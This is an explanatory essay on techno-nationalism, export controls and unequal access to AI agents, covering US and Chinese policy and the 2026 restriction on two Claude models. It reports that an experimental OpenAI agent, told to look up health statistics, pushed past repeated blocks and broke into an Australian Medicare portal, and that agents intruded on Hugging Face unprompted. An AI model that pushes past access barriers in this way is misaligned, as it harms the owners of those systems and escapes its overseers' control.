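# Techno-nationalism, cooperation on AI safety, and fair access to AI agents across countries

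## AI agents, the countries that build them, and risks that cross borders

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the models behind the most capable agents, and these companies, and sometimes their governments, set the terms on which people elsewhere use the models. Governments increasingly guard the technology as a national asset, but they also have a reason to cooperate, because agents can do damage in countries that had no part in building them. Researchers have begun to ask how these two pressures will affect which countries can use capable agents, and on what conditions.

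### From chatbot to agent

The usual distinction is that an AI agent performs tasks independently on a user's behalf, while a chatbot responds to questions and instructions (as in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026).

Suppose a railway cancels a train and owes a passenger a refund. A chatbot can explain the rules and perhaps draft a letter, but she has to do the rest herself. An agent with access to her email and a web browser can do the whole task. It searches her inbox for the ticket, reads the conditions on the railway's website, works out that she qualifies, and fills in the claim form. When the site rejects the booking number, the agent finds a second reference number in the email and successfully submits the form with that. Two weeks later it checks whether the money has arrived and, if not, writes to customer service.

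The chatbot and the agent may well run on the same model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce language and computer code. They differ mostly in the software around the model, called scaffolding. The scaffolding passes the model's output to a tool such as the browser, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that people with access to a model therefore don't necessarily have access to a working agent. Good scaffolding is still new and complex, a handful of providers control most of it, and it takes some expertise to use well.

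The same paper gives two reasons why agents differ from earlier technologies that only some people had. The first is that agents allow delegation at scale. A firm that can run a thousand agents at once is more like an employer with a large staff than the owner of a better tool. The second is that agents will interact with each other. If the railway uses its own agent to contest refund claims, the passenger's result depends partly on whose agent is better. Someone with a weak agent, or none, may end up worse off than before anyone had one.

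### Why so few companies build the models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build such models in the United States, and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build models at or near that level in China. A few developers work elsewhere, such as Mistral in France.

Few countries build frontier AI models, mostly because of the cost. To train one, a company runs a very large number of specialised chips together for weeks or months. Few firms design such chips, and fewer can manufacture them. The chips also need data centres with enough power to run them, and the company has to pay for nearly all of this before it knows how good the model will be. Sharp and colleagues call compute costs and capital the most immediate constraint on who has access to powerful agents, since only a few major technology firms can afford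 the investment. The United States and China have firms of that size, along with the engineers and the large home markets that help cover the cost. Most other countries lack at least one of these.

Running a trained model also costs money, because it uses computing power each time it reads or writes text. Providers usually charge by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word. A chatbot can answer the passenger's question in one exchange, but the agent's errand might take dozens, because the model has to read every page it opens and decide what to do next. Prices per token have been falling, but harder tasks use more tokens, and more capable models generally cost more per token. So even a country that never trains its own model needs data centres, or the money to rent someone else's, for many of its people to use agents.

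### Hosted access and open-weight models

Countries that do not build frontier models get them in two ways. The first is hosted access, in which the model runs on the provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Users need no special hardware and usually get the provider's best product. A small accounting firm in Nairobi can, in principle, use the same model as a bank in New York.

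The provider can take all of this back by closing an account, leaving a country, raising the price or capping the number of requests. It can also replace the model with a newer one that behaves differently, which may break an agent that a business built around the old one. Sharp and colleagues add that users may be unable to adapt a hosted model to their own private data. The provider's own government can also order it to cut people off.

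An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are published for anyone to download. Anyone with the hardware can run the model without asking permission, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and retrain it for a local language or a national health service. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies. It can only decline to publish the next version, which leaves existing copies working but falling behind the most capable models.

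Users of open-weight models depend instead on access to chips, engineers and electricity, and a government that restricts chip exports can limit what people abroad do with a model they already have. Many users will rent computers from a cloud company, which can also close their accounts. For reasons like these, Sharp and colleagues regard neither route as inherently fairer. They also note that much of an agent's value comes from its connections to outside services. The passenger's agent is of little use if the railway blocks agents from its website, whichever kind of model it runs on.

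Hosting a model has safety advantages over releasing its weights. A provider that hosts a model can monitor for misuse, block abusers and fix a fault for all users at once. It can't do any of this for copies that people have downloaded. The same control that lets a provider intervene when an agent goes wrong also makes hosted access precarious for foreign users.

### A risk that one country cannot remove alone

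A shared risk is a danger that one country's AI can create for others, so no country can remove it alone. Australia experienced a small example in June 2026.

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training and evaluating an experimental model internally, without all the safeguards of its public products. (Evaluating a model means running structured tests of what it can do and how it behaves.) The work included research questions like those users might ask, one of which was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. According to the company's statement, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model should have answered from published statistics.

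Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) on 24 September, Anthony Albanese said that the agent had met repeated blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". The same kind of persistence got the passenger her refund, but here the agent used it to get past a deliberate barrier.

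The agent retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics and wrote files to the server. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that it reached any patient's records. In its first email to the Australian authorities, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. But less than three weeks later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the unauthorised access and, according to IT-Online, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

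The Australian government learned of the incident late. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, but OpenAI did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. It used an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI had sent it. Australia was responsible for some of the delay, but not for most of the twelve weeks between the break-in and the email.

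At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and called the company's response "not good enough", The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon also agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email.

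OpenAI had disclosed a larger incident earlier, in July 2026. During a test, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for download. The National (2026) reported that the agents had not been specifically instructed to do so. The intrusion prompted the review of old records in which OpenAI found the Australian case, and a United Nations scientific panel on AI made the intrusion the subject of its first brief.

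One could fairly describe the Medicare incident as an ordinary security flaw rather than a shared risk. The damage was slight, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. Better defences might well have kept the agent out, and Australia can repair its own portal without a treaty.

Repairing the portal makes Australia a harder target but does not remove the source of the danger. Nobody in Australia had bought this model or agreed to host it. OpenAI had not released it anywhere, so Australian rules about which AI products may be sold would not have applied to it. A foreign company made the decisions that mattered, such as which safeguards to leave off during a test. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents in which its agents did things that nobody intended. These organisations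 can each fix their own systems but can do little about the next test. Kwon also pointed out that others could use agents in this way deliberately.

The Australian government responded on 21 September by joining more than 20 other countries in backing a call, initiated by the leaders of Finland and Norway, for control of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November Albanese announced that AI companies would have to report such incidents and that a new regulator would be able to fine them, with legislation to follow in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that notification had until then been at their discretion.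 Such a law should work reasonably well on a company that wants to do business in Australia, but it is harder to see how it would affect a developer with no customers or staff there. This is roughly why The Indian Express' editorial *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley* called for international standards on testing, incident disclosure and emergency response.

### Where access comes in

Sharp and three colleagues, including Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, briefly connect safety and access, which so far have looked like separate problems. Their paper first appeared in 2025 and was revised in August 2026. They write mostly about how unequal access to agents (in availability, quality and quantity) could lead to unequal power among people and organisations, but they add that similar dynamics extend to competition between states.

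They briefly warn that governments might restrict foreign access to AI agents, as they already restrict exports of the chips that AI needs, on grounds of national security. As agents become more capable, governments might keep the best ones at home and let foreigners have versions that plan less well or have less freedom to act. Differences in power between countries would then be built into the agents themselves. Diverging national rules would make things worse, because a large multinational can afford to comply with many sets of rules and a small competitor often cannot.

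According to the paper, an emerging international consensus on AI safety and responsible use could provide "at least some basis for more coordinated and equitable governance". The paper states this in one sentence without arguing for it, citing a review of dialogues between China and Western countries and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, and then turns to the slowness of institutions.

Governments that agree about a danger have something to coordinate on, so "coordinated" is plausible, but the paper does not explain why the result would also be "equitable." Two governments could accept the same test results for the same model, yet one might conclude that it is safe enough to sell abroad and the other that it is too dangerous to export. A third country that wants to use the model therefore cannot tell from their agreement what access it will get. A safety consensus might bring usable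 agents to more countries, or it might give the leading countries a respectable reason to keep the best ones to themselves.

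## What techno-nationalism means and which AI policies fit it

Techno-nationalism is the view that a nation's security and wealth depend on its own technological lead, which the state should build and guard. The term also covers policies based on that view. Bans on exporting AI chips are the obvious example, but a programme to sell American AI to as many countries as possible can fit too. A government that wants to keep a lead has a reason to withhold an AI agent from other countries even after tests show that it is safe, whereas a government that withheld it only because of the danger can then release it.

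### Origins and criticism of the term

As Park recounts in *The Review Article on Technonationalism*, the American economist Robert Reich first used the term "techno-nationalism" in 1987, when Fujitsu, a Japanese electronics company, was trying to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild. Fairchild supplied components for military equipment, including the communication systems that control nuclear missiles. The defence and commerce secretaries and the Central Intelligence Agency asked the White House to block the sale on national security grounds, and Fairchild called it off under the pressure. But Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled company, which suggests that the officials worried less about foreign ownership in general than about Japan, which seemed to be overtaking the United States in chips.

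Reich disapproved of techno-nationalism. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Plea to Revamp National Psyche*, he regarded new American duties on Japanese electronics as a smoke screen, because many "American" companies were Japanese-American hybrids. But he thought countries still had national interests. In *Biting Hands That Feed Us*, Reich (1991) argued that a country should raise the value of what its citizens can contribute to worldwide business, and that doing so also adds to the wealth of other countries.

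Other scholars used the word more neutrally. Samuels (1994), in *Rich Nation, Strong Army*, studied how Japan became a leader in technology with both civilian and military uses. Park adopts his definition of techno-nationalism as the belief that technology is fundamental to national security, so a country has to make it at home, spread it through the economy and nurture it to become rich and strong. Japanese leaders held this belief in the nineteenth century, when their country was far behind. So one of the standard cases of techno-nationalism is a country trying to catch up, which fits poorly with any definition that refers to a lead.

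By the 1990s the term covered much more than military suppliers. Ostry and Nelson (1995), in *Techno-nationalism and techno-globalism*, discussed its rise together with industrial policy, and Park reads the book as an account of how France, Germany, the United States and Japan favoured their own high-tech firms. Such firms can rarely earn back their investment at home, so they need foreign customers, as the book explains, and exclusion brings a risk of trade and subsidy wars. Frontier AI models are an extreme case because of their enormous costs before the first sale. Park objects that once the word covers any favour to a domestic firm, it loses its connection to security and is hard to tell from mercantilism.

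The historian David Edgerton (2007) argues in *The Contradictions of Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism* that techno-nationalism is an ideology rather than a description of any policy. He says the same of techno-globalism, the belief that technology is dissolving nations into one world economy. In *The Shock of the Old*, Edgerton (2008) challenges techno-nationalism's underlying assumption that countries grow rich by inventing things. In the 1980s Italy overtook Britain in output per head while spending much less on research and development. Spain was one of Europe's faster-growing economies in the 1980s and 1990s, though it spent less than 1% of its national income on research. The Soviet Union spent 2.9% of its national income in the late 1960s, as much as the United States, and by the end of that decade had more scientists and engineers in research than any other country. Yet it is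 reputed to have contributed almost nothing new to modern industry, although Edgerton thinks this reputation may be unfair.

His explanation is that countries get most of their technology from abroad. Germans invented the petrol-driven car, but by 1914 the United States made far more cars than any other country. He allows one partial exception, the mid-twentieth-century United States, which dominated both world production and invention. He points out that Western analysts apply the term "techno-nationalism" mainly to Japan and China, as if their own countries had never been techno-nationalist.

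This evidence is about growth and has little bearing on security. Italy's success does not show that American officials were wrong to worry about missile components. The evidence also comes from countries that could buy or copy what others had invented. When a foreign government forbids the sale of the best chips or agents to a country, that country loses the access to foreign technology that Edgerton thinks matters. If he is right, access to agents made elsewhere may be worth more to most countries than the ability to make their own.

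### Five policies that resemble it

Techno-nationalism overlaps with several older kinds of policy, and one question for each helps tell them apart. A "yes" answer suggests the policy on the left, while a "no" leaves techno-nationalism as a possible explanation.

| Policy | What it is for | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Protectionism | Shielding home producers from foreign competition | Would the government do the same for shoes? |
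| Mercantilism | Gaining wealth and power by exporting as much as possible and controlling key goods | Would the government gladly sell its best product to anyone who can pay? |
| Industrial policy | Building up an industry with subsidies, training or public orders | Would the policy still count as a success if foreign industries did equally well? |
| Digital sovereignty | Keeping data and computer systems under a country's own control | Would a foreign supplier do, if it obeyed local law and could not cut off the service? |
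| Security control | Keeping dangerous goods from people who would misuse them | Would the government drop the rule if the danger went away, even if its lead shrank as a result? |

In the Fairchild case, American officials would hardly have opposed the sale of a shoe company. It is less clear whether they would have opposed the Fairchild sale if the army had found another supplier for its components, but many probably would have, because they feared Japan's progress as well as the loss of a contractor. Governments usually have several motives, so the answers to such questions are a matter of degree. The details of a measure, such as whom it exempts and what it charges for, are often a better guide to those motives than the official explanation.

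### Policies that restrict

An export control is a legal limit on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The main American controls on AI date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. BIS said China could use them to modernise its armed forces and abuse human rights. The rule covered every buyer in China, including hospitals as well as weapons laboratories. The stated aims could explain that breadth, because the same chip can serve both and the seller can't easily check how it is used. But three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said in a speech that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, rather than stay only a couple of generations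 ahead as it had before. That goal is quite close to the definition of techno-nationalism.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world with the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers. The framework let a small group of close allies buy chips almost freely and barred sales to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. It capped how much computing power each remaining country, including India and Poland, could import, so a Polish university's supply of chips would have depended on how Washington ranked Poland. The rule would also have restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. Its stated purpose was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the most powerful systems in trusted places.

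The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, saying that it burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by treating them as second-rate. The disagreement was mostly about method, since the administration's own aim was no more modest. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* notes that an executive order that January had made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already described two camps in Washington, one that wanted to confine powerful AI to a few close allies and another that wanted to entrench American products in foreign markets before anyone else could. A third, smaller position was to trade exports for political concessions.

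All three ideas seem to appear in the rules on the H200, one of the more powerful chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Early in 2026 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell it to China if American customers had enough supply and Nvidia handed over 25% of the revenue, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. The Commerce Department also had to review each buyer.

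Only the review has much to do with security. Giving the American government a share of the price doesn't make a chip less useful to an army. The condition on supply gives American firms priority, as one would expect from a government that wants to keep a lead. There are also doubts about how strict the review has been. The New York Times found an empty building at the listed address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, whose owners have ties to a private equity firm under American restrictions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

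For a long time few chips reached China. On 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese firms were getting licences, but deliveries remained negligible under scrutiny from both Beijing and Washington. China had also begun to ration the chip. When the first H200s reached the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent in August, they came under Chinese import licences granted case by case, and most of each company's American allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. James connects these limits to China's pursuit of independence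 in semiconductors. Chinese chipmakers need customers in order to improve, and a better American chip takes those customers away.

The United States then turned to chips outside mainland China. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can often rent time on one in a foreign data centre. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or 19 other countries. TechCrunch estimates that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS considers applications case by case, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).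 The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Framework.

It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, on the grounds that buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the Commerce Department said that the rule closes a way around existing restrictions and that the United States still wants the world to adopt its technology. The rule makes sense as a security control, because there is little point in banning the sale of chips while allowing their rental. But it also burdens people who have done nothing wrong, such as a Brazilian university that wants its own large cluster and now needs its supplier to get a US licence.

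China also restricts exports. Since August 2023, Chinese exporters have needed licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In December 2024, the commerce ministry banned their sale to the United States, one day after a new round of American chip controls. In October 2025, it announced much wider rules on rare earths, a group of metals important for magnets and chipmaking machinery. The rules also covered the technology for processing these metals and some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material. The ministry cited national security, but the next month it suspended the October rules until November 2026 as part of a truce with the United States. Since it was willing to suspend them in a trade deal, security was probably not its only reason for the rules. They look mainly like a bargaining tool, which works because China processes most of the world's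 rare earths.

### Policies that offer access

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", included a plan to export what it called the full American AI stack, from chips and data centres to models and applications. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) says this export plan was largely overlooked at the time. The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October 2025, according to Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership* (2025).

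Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, presented the programme's details at a summit in India in 2026. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) describes how the programme offers loans through institutions such as the World Bank and the Export-Import Bank. It would also integrate partner countries' leading AI companies into the American stack and send technical volunteers through the Peace Corps to help governments use AI in public services. This could widen access considerably. A country with money for chips but few engineers may benefit more from the volunteers than from the loans.

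Its supporters are open about what the United States would gain. In *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, the America First Policy Institute calls for American AI to become "the global default". Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, presents export promotion as a way to win world markets before China can produce enough to compete, and to settle the contest through spheres of influence instead of war.

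Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, has also written the fullest account of the policy as mercantilism, a seventeenth-century doctrine under which European powers grew strong by exporting as much as they could on terms they controlled. Leicht argues that the administration followed this doctrine when it dropped the Diffusion Framework, agreed to large chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and allowed sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip than the H200. He notes that these decisions looked inconsistent, and many critics saw them only as favours to business.

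On this reading, the seller wants market share now because customers who build on American models will find it hard to leave later. The seller also insists on selling the whole package, because a buyer who gets only chips can run any model on them, including a Chinese one, while a buyer who gets an American data centre running American models on American chips can do only what the owner allows. Leicht compares such a data centre to a chartered company's fort, an outpost on foreign soil where the trading power kept its own rules, and he says the Emirates are paying for one on their own territory. He defends even the H20 sales on similar grounds, arguing that they leave Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers and keep China dependent on an American product.

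The November 2026 rule fits the comparison fairly well. It exempts chips going to companies with headquarters in the United States that meet reporting requirements, so an American company can fill a data centre in Malaysia without the new licence, while a Malaysian company cannot. The reason may be practical, since BIS can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. Either way, the rule makes it easier for Malaysia to host foreign-owned computing power than to have its own.

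Leicht thinks that most countries do better under this policy than under the one it replaced. They have to pay and give up some control, but their access no longer depends on being a close ally, so countries like India and Poland can buy it. He may have been too confident about how reliable that access would be. Scott and Pan reported at the start of June 2026 that allies feared a "kill switch", with which Washington could shut down their AI systems to win a diplomatic dispute. The June order then cut foreign users off from two Claude models, and new licence requirements that year covered five countries that had not needed licences before.

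The mercantilist reading also doesn't account for some of the programme's advocates, who want the government to favour strategically important customers over those who pay best. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* warns that companies would pursue lucrative customers over strategic ones without government direction, and recommends concentrating on treaty allies and important undecided states. A poor country in neither group would be a low priority whether exports followed profit or strategy.

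China's offer differs in that its companies publish many of their best models as open weights, which the government has made part of its foreign policy. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The agreement commits WAICO to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. In *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua presents WAICO as an answer to the needs of developing countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended and spoke warmly of WAICO.

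The next day President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists his other pledges, including cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and ASEAN and the use of Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning system, in 30 countries. In September, at a summit in New Delhi of the BRICS group of large emerging economies, he added help with an open-source AI community, language models and smart factories, according to The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all*. These pledges are modest, and worth less than the models themselves. A thousand training places a year, shared among all developing countries, are too few to staff many ministries, and none of the pledges guarantees anyone the computing power to run agents.

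Sam Daws, an adviser to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues for open models in an interview with the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He says universities and companies can adapt them at low cost to local languages and needs, such as farming in sub-Saharan Africa. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the technical point is sound.

Whether offers like these are techno-nationalist depends on what they are meant to achieve. Like a ban, an offer can support a country's lead if it ties customers to the supplier and leaves rivals without a market. A practical test is whether the supplier would still make the offer if customers could leave whenever they liked. The American programme does badly on this test when its goal is to become the default. It does better when it follows advice like that of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which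 recommends building infrastructure inside the buyer's country, hiding the buyer's data from the operator, and helping buyers evaluate the models themselves.

Chinese open-weight models create less dependence, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy. They also give away much of the technical advantage that a techno-nationalist would want to guard. Releasing them may still be good national strategy for a country in second place, since free models make it harder for the leader to charge for its own. Other Chinese products do make buyers dependent on a foreign supplier. Alibaba and Huawei sell "AI in a box" packages that combine Huawei chips with Alibaba's cloud services and ready-trained models for countries with little expertise, according to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025).

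### Sovereign AI in countries that do not lead

Many countries have responded to these offers by trying to build more for themselves. They call this sovereign AI, which Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri define as developing, deploying and governing AI on a country's own terms. Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026) reports Scanlon and Chilukuri's warning to the United States that many governments would rather define sovereignty themselves than accept Washington's version.

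The programmes differ a good deal. In 2024, India approved a national AI mission with a budget of roughly $1.25 billion to subsidise computing power and pay Indian developers to train models. The European Union has set up "AI Factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers, and has proposed a package of laws on technological sovereignty. The United Arab Emirates has published its own open-weight models since 2023, and Saudi Arabia founded a state-backed AI company, Humain, in 2025. Both Gulf states run their data centres largely on American chips, so their spending has improved their position in a supply chain that others control.

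Taken literally, the definition of techno-nationalism leaves most of this out, because India has no lead to guard and a billion dollars will not give it one. But Samuels's account of techno-nationalism is based on nineteenth-century Japan, which had no lead either. It is probably better to ask, as with digital sovereignty, whether India would still want to train its own agent if it could have a foreign one that obeyed Indian law and that no foreign government could switch off. A government that would still want its own, because it wants national champions or hopes to overtake the leaders, is techno-nationalist in the full sense, while one that would not is protecting itself against foreign control. Scott and Pan attribute much of Europe's programme to this protective motive, specifically fear of the kill switch, but they also describe governments that want to revive slow economies and give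 public contracts to local firms.

The two also differ in how they affect people in other countries. Nobody in Brazil loses anything when India trains a model in Hindi, and some people abroad will gain if the developers publish the weights. US caps on chip exports, however, leave some buyers abroad without chips. The harm from a late starter's self-reliance falls mostly on its own citizens, who may have to use a worse agent because the state insists on a domestic one. In early 2026, Scott and Pan considered such preferences for local suppliers more a risk than a reality.

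It is unclear whether self-reliance works. *Techno-Nationalism versus Techno-Globalism*, an article on Asia's newly industrialised economies, attributes their success in closing the technology gap to openness from the 1960s on. Edgerton likewise finds that the fastest-growing countries of the twentieth century were poor, spent little on invention and imitated on a huge scale. Leicht and Ball (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI in *The Race Worth Winning*. They think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies.

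Japan is a reason for some caution here. After the war it eagerly borrowed foreign technology as part of a plan to become self-reliant by learning to make the products itself. Park also describes how work for the military helped Japan's civilian manufacturers. A country might do the same with open-weight models by training its own engineers on a Chinese or American one. Edgerton, drawing on the philosopher Ernest Gellner, suggests that nationalism has often been a way of joining the modern world with dignity, and much of sovereign AI looks like that.

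### The case for techno-nationalism

A defender of techno-nationalism can accept most of Edgerton's history and still think that AI agents are different. Italy did not need better cars than Britain's to prosper. But when agents attack computer systems, the outcome depends on whether the defender's agent is better than the attacker's, and a good but second-best agent may lose every time. An army or a criminal group could order intrusions like those at Hugging Face and in Australia. On this view, a country needs to lead in AI agents, because keeping dangerous goods from its enemies will not help if they can build something better.

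One version of the argument appeals to safety. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow down and said that any worldwide agreement should protect the lead of the United States and its allies. A company that pauses for extra tests can lose its place if a rival is only a few months behind, so a comfortable lead gives it time to be careful. This assumes that whoever leads will use the time that way. Protecting the lead also gives the rival no obvious reason to cooperate, and a country far from the frontier may wonder what it would get in return.

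Suppliers can also be unreliable, and the best evidence of this is techno-nationalist policies themselves. In 1987, American officials worried about depending on Japanese chips. Now European officials worry about depending on American chips, and American manufacturers worry about depending on Chinese gallium. These worries are reasonable. Once one government has used its position to cut others off, the rest have good reason to want production at home, even at a higher price. That is a strong case for having a second source, but the source can be a friendly neighbour or a stock of open-weight models, neither of which requires a national lead.

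The remaining argument is about democracy. In the 1990s critics of techno-globalism objected to its promise that technology would make large institutions unnecessary. Schultz (1996) circulated one such essay on a mailing list. It includes Reich, who named techno-nationalism, among the writers who had strengthened that belief. Without a state behind them, citizens have little hold over a powerful company. A government with the developers on its own soil can order tests and inspect laboratories, and voters can remove it if it does the job badly, which is more direct control than an international body offers.

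This is true, and it is a good reason for Americans to want AI companies under American law. It is a weaker reason for people in other countries to accept the arrangement. American voters can, at least in principle, make OpenAI test its models more carefully, but the Australians whose Medicare portal one of those models entered have no such power. A longer American lead would not give them more say.

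## The June 2026 US order that cut off foreign access to two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. By that night nobody, including Americans, could use them. The order treated the use of a hosted model as an export, and it applied to Britain, whose experts had helped to test the safeguards. The department lifted the order 18 days later.

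### The lists of approved users

In April, two months before the order, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to only about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to let companies and agencies repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. When Anthropic wanted to expand it to about 120 organisations, the White House objected.

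The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a reprint of a Washington Post story, reports that Anthropic later submitted a longer list, naming 111 organisations due to get early access to Mythos, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic then disclosed that roughly 50 more organisations already had access. Two unnamed White House officials said the company took days to identify them, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications firm the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly withdrew that firm's access. An unnamed person close to the company denied that it had withheld any partner's name.

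The officials said they began to consider export controls at this point, weeks before the order. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency favoured them, but others in the administration thought the step too drastic.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

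A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that invites developers to let the government test their models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order had hardly begun to operate in June because officials had 60 days to decide which models needed the extra scrutiny.

Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and the company alerted the administration. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release before turning to export law. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 on Friday afternoon.

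Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic would need an individual licence to supply either model to any destination in the world or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes this passage and notes that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited a rule that lets the department require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he also relied on a 2018 law's power over emerging technologies, which an export control expert said the department had never used before.

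Anthropic complied the same evening by switching both models off for everyone, though its older models stayed available. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Americans therefore lost access along with foreign users. One Seattle entrepreneur, who had been using Fable 5 to write software for his new company, told the Washington Post that the loss would slow him down but not stop him.

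### How using a model in California can count as an export

An ordinary export control applies to goods that cross a border. An American company shipping a controlled chip checks where it is going, who is buying it and what it will be used for, but not the nationality of the warehouse worker who packs it.

Technical knowledge is harder to control because people can carry it abroad in their heads. If a chipmaker in California shows a controlled manufacturing process to an Indian engineer on a work visa, she can take what she has learned back to India. American law therefore treats the demonstration as an export to India, known as a "deemed export", even though nothing has left the building. A "foreign person" here is broadly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so a green card holder would not need a licence. The rule is workable in a laboratory because the employer knows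 the engineer's nationality from her hiring papers and can apply for a licence in her name.

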